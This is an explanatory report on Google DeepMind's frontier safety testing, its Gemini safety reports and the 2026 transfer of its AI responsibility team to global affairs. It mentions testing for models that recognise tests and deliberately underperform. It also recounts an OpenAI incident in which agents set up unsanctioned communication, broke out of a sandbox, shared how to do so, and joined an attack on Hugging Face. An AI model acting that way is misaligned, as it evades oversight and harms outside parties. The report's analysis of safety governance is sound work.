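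Under its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. It also sets lower alert thresholds for early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels but reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. It solved 6 of 12 hard challenges on a new test of hacking skills, at the level of an experienced professional. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

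The outside testers could turn off safety filters this time, but they concentrated on a preview version labelled 05-06 and did not test the final one. Google DeepMind's own assessment of weapons risks left open-ended expert review of chemistry to these testers, so the final version had no such review of its chemical risks.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared what AI companies had published about tests for biological and chemical risks. It rated the level of detail as moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro and high for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, and found no such tests for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

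### Safety reports up to Gemini 4

Google published more in the following year. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contained more basic information than earlier cards, and a separate report covered severe risks. By autumn 2026 the company had a much longer document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for its newest flagship model. The report's table of contents runs past page 90 and lists an assessment of the model's alignment and a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them.

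| | *Gemini*, on Gemini 1.0 | *Gemini 2.5* | Google DeepMind, on Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks covered | Weapons, hacking, persuasion and deception, self-proliferation, situational awareness | Weapons, hacking, automated AI research, deceptive alignment | Weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Outside testing | December 2023 version, with filters mostly on | Preview version, with filters optional | Separate sections for weapons, hacking and manipulation |

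The report on Argon also appeared sooner. On 30 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google was giving Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the latest version of Argon's card to 13 October, so the company published the card within about two weeks of that news report. On 10 November, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* that Google had released another model in the series to the general public.

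Longer reports do not give outsiders more power over a release. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a governance section to its Frontier Safety Framework. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the section thin and noted that the framework still relied on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

The number of releases has also changed the work. DeepMind was able to consult widely before it released AlphaFold. The list of Gemini model cards has 16 entries dated between February and early November 2026, for models that produce text, images or speech. Google does not repeat every test for each one. For Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the severe-risk results for Gemini 3 Pro, because Flash is less capable. This is a sensible way to save effort if the company is right about which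 model is more capable in each area.

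## Why did Google move its AI responsibility team to global affairs in 2026?

By late August 2026 Google had told about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility at Google DeepMind that they would move to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The move was planned for early September. The team tested AI models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reviewed the internal email announcing the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The Journal also saw discussions on an internal message board, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

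Google said it wanted to bring its responsibility teams closer together. The transfer was also part of a wider effort to integrate DeepMind with the rest of the company, as was a change in DeepMind's leadership three weeks earlier.

### The August reorganisation

On 5 August, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced changes to Google DeepMind's leadership. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*) and became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily management of the division as senior vice-president. He had been its chief technology officer and chief AI architect (AFP, 2026, *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role*).

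Google was under commercial pressure at the time. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, while OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models. Several leading researchers, including one of the leaders of the Gemini project, had left for competitors. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, was leaving to start a company, though Google said this was unrelated to Hassabis's change of role. Co-founder Sergey Brin had spent recent months urging important AI staff to go all in on Gemini, according to two people cited in Cai's *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (2026).

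According to 鲍's Chinese summary, *诺贝尔奖得主让位，联合创始人布林复出*, the Financial Times described a shift of control from London to California. Kavukcuoglu had moved to Google's headquarters the year before and sat at the desk next to Brin's. Some senior managers thought Hassabis paid too little attention to making money from AI. His decision to make AlphaFold free was one source of friction, because the project brought in very little revenue relative to its cost. DeepMind's own review committee had endorsed the free release, and it was the company's best-known example of responsible practice, but some managers saw it as poor business sense. A person close to Google disputed that there was any tension and pointed out that Hassabis had led the first release of Gemini.

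Hassabis gave a different reason for stepping back. According to a second Chinese summary, 赵's *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, Bloomberg reported that he wanted more time for the larger questions raised by AGI, including regulation. In July he had proposed an American-led self-regulatory body for the AI industry, modelled on the one that oversees US brokerage firms. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, thought the change mostly made an existing arrangement official, since Kavukcuoglu had been running the research for some time.

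These events help explain the transfer, but they don't prove what caused it. Kavukcuoglu now reported directly to Pichai and had an overdue model to deliver. In a division concentrating on Gemini, a responsibility team could easily look like something central Google should run. Global affairs also had experience with such work. Its office of compliance and integrity had housed RESIN, the earlier team that checked projects against Google's AI Principles, according to OODA Loop. There is no evidence that Google moved the team to weaken its tests.

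Still, the decision partly conflicts with what Google had said two years earlier. In April 2024, Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind so that they would be near the people building the models. In 2026, Google instead wanted responsibility staff to be near one another. Both aims are sensible, but the second meant giving up some of the first, which Google's brief public explanation did not mention.

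### Was the team ReDI?

The team that Google moved to global affairs was probably ReDI, at least in large part. Blueprint for Free Speech calls it an "AI responsibility" team and names none of its members, so identifying it as ReDI depends mainly on comparing the two teams' duties.

ReDI worked on weapons risks. In an undated advertisement, Google DeepMind sought a *Chemist* for ReDI to design and run safety tests on language models' knowledge of chemistry. It called the role "pivotal in deciding when and how" to release its most advanced systems. ReDI's *Nuclear Engineer* would develop and maintain tests for nuclear and radiological risks. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* has also listed a vacancy for a principal virologist in ReDI.

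The clearest link dates from after the transfer. Wilkins (2026), in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists*, described an advertisement for a nuclear expert to join a ReDI team working on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. So ReDI had a unit for the first of the two duties that the Journal reported.

ReDI fits the Journal's description less closely on chatbot psychology. The Journal described a team that carried out studies, but the psychologist ReDI wanted to hire in 2025 would mainly have written guidelines and tests.

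Other groups at Google DeepMind had similar duties. An advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations* covers weapons risks, hacking and harmful manipulation, which is close to the psychological work. The job includes building new tests and attacking models to find their weaknesses. However, this group's main task was to build defences, and Google DeepMind placed it inside the Gemini Safety team. Staff in a Gemini team seem unlikely to have complained of losing sight of Gemini in this way unless Google had moved them as well.

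The 90 people may also have included staff from outside ReDI. Google DeepMind has advertised for a *Research Engineer, Responsibility Engineering*, which suggests that at least one other group had "responsibility" in its name. Some of the Responsible AI staff who arrived from Google Research in 2024 may have joined ReDI, and others may have formed separate teams that Google moved along with it in 2026.

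Google was still advertising for ReDI staff under the DeepMind name in October, more than a month after the planned transfer, so it is unclear whether ReDI moved. The team may have kept its name and DeepMind branding in global affairs, or Google may have reused an old job description. It is also possible that ReDI stayed at DeepMind, or that Google split the team and kept the weapons specialists there. A split of that kind fits less well with the Journal's report, which listed weapons testing among the departing team's duties. The internal email, or a new job title for one of ReDI's managers, could show what happened.

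### What the staff objected to

Shopifreaks reported that team members told their managers the move would make their research less independent and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. They feared that with less access to the developers' work, they might not know which questions to study. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that people inside the company worried about the team's ability to find cybersecurity threats in new models. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, some staff asked to join research teams that were staying at DeepMind, and Google refused. It is unclear how many of the 90 shared these objections.

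Google replied that many of its teams worked on safety and responsibility. It said that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

The staff complained about both independence and access, and the move affects the two differently. Independence means that people with an interest in the result can't influence a test, and access is how much the testers can see. An outside auditor usually has plenty of independence but little access, while an engineer on the Gemini team has the reverse. Google DeepMind had tried to get some of both in its assurance evaluations by using testers who worked outside the development team but in the same division.

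The staff's case is mixed on independence. If the team had stayed, its testers and the Gemini developers would both have worked under Kavukcuoglu, whose job was to release models. A tester who recommended a delay would have created a problem for the head of their own division. Moving the team to another division removes that conflict of interest, so the testers could become more independent in this respect.

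But global affairs also tries to influence what governments think of Google and what rules they pass. A study finding that a chatbot harms some of its users would make that harder, because legislators could cite it. The risk of interference is probably greatest for research that the team wants to publish, such as the studies of chatbots' psychological effects. Global affairs would have less reason to interfere with a private warning that a model could help someone build a weapon, and the company would keep most details of the tests behind such a warning secret anyway.

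The complaint about access is more convincing. To test a model well, people need early versions, including versions without safety filters, and need to know what the developers want it to do. Staff in global affairs are still Google employees and should be able to see much more than the outside groups that tested Gemini 1.0. Google could guarantee them a copy of every model well before launch. But Google would find it harder to replace what they learned from working alongside the developers, such as early news that a new training method had produced an unexpected ability.

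An incident at OpenAI that summer lends some support to the worry about threats. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, OpenAI reported that 1,200 of its AI agents had built their own message board after failing to complete a task, although they were not meant to be able to communicate. Some broke out of the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, and told the others how. About 700 then joined an attack on the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Such problems can appear while a developer is still testing a model internally, so a responsibility team that sees only a nearly finished model, or hears about its behaviour weeks later, could miss them.

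Google's claim about influence may still be right. A larger group of responsibility teams could share tests and experts, and a senior executive outside DeepMind might support an unwelcome finding more readily than one with a model to release. Much of the team's influence depends on how its test results reach the people who decide on releases. Before the move, the results reached them through the Responsibility and Safety Council. Moving the testers to another division does not by itself give them more power over a launch. Google's case would have been stronger if it had explained how the team would get early access to models and who would settle disputes with the developers.

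The refused transfers are harder to judge. Google had a practical reason to refuse them, since letting everyone who was worried stay behind might have left global affairs with a responsibility team that lacked its best researchers. But the people who asked to stay presumably knew what access their work required. Refusing them also risked losing them from the company, and specialists in fields such as nuclear weapons physics who can also test AI models are hard to replace.

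### Testing since September

After the planned move, Google kept recruiting people to test its models for weapons risks. Wilkins reported in October that the nuclear expert would test whether models could help spread fission, fusion and thermonuclear weapons. The salary was about $174,000 to $252,000, plus a 15 per cent bonus. Candidates needed experience working with an American government laboratory and knowledge of policy in an area such as arms control or nuclear stockpile maintenance. It is unclear whether Google was replacing people who had left or enlarging the team.

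This kind of testing is difficult because much of what a tester would most like to ask about is secret, and a company cannot put classified weapons questions to a chatbot. Google therefore wanted tests that were "demonstrably unclassified", and preferred candidates who could build them from "dual use science proxies", which are problems in open science that require some of the same knowledge as weapons work. One subject listed in the advertisement is radiation hydrodynamics, the study of how intense radiation and very hot matter affect each other, which matters for both laser fusion experiments and thermonuclear weapons. A model that does well on the open problems may also do well on the secret ones, but the proxies are an imperfect guide because some steps in building a weapon have no harmless equivalent.

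Google also kept publishing test results, including the long safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. But Google was giving Argon to selected partners by 30 September, only a few weeks after the planned move, so the team had probably designed many of the tests, and may have run some, while still part of DeepMind. Models that Google develops entirely under the new arrangement will be better evidence of whether the testers have kept their access.
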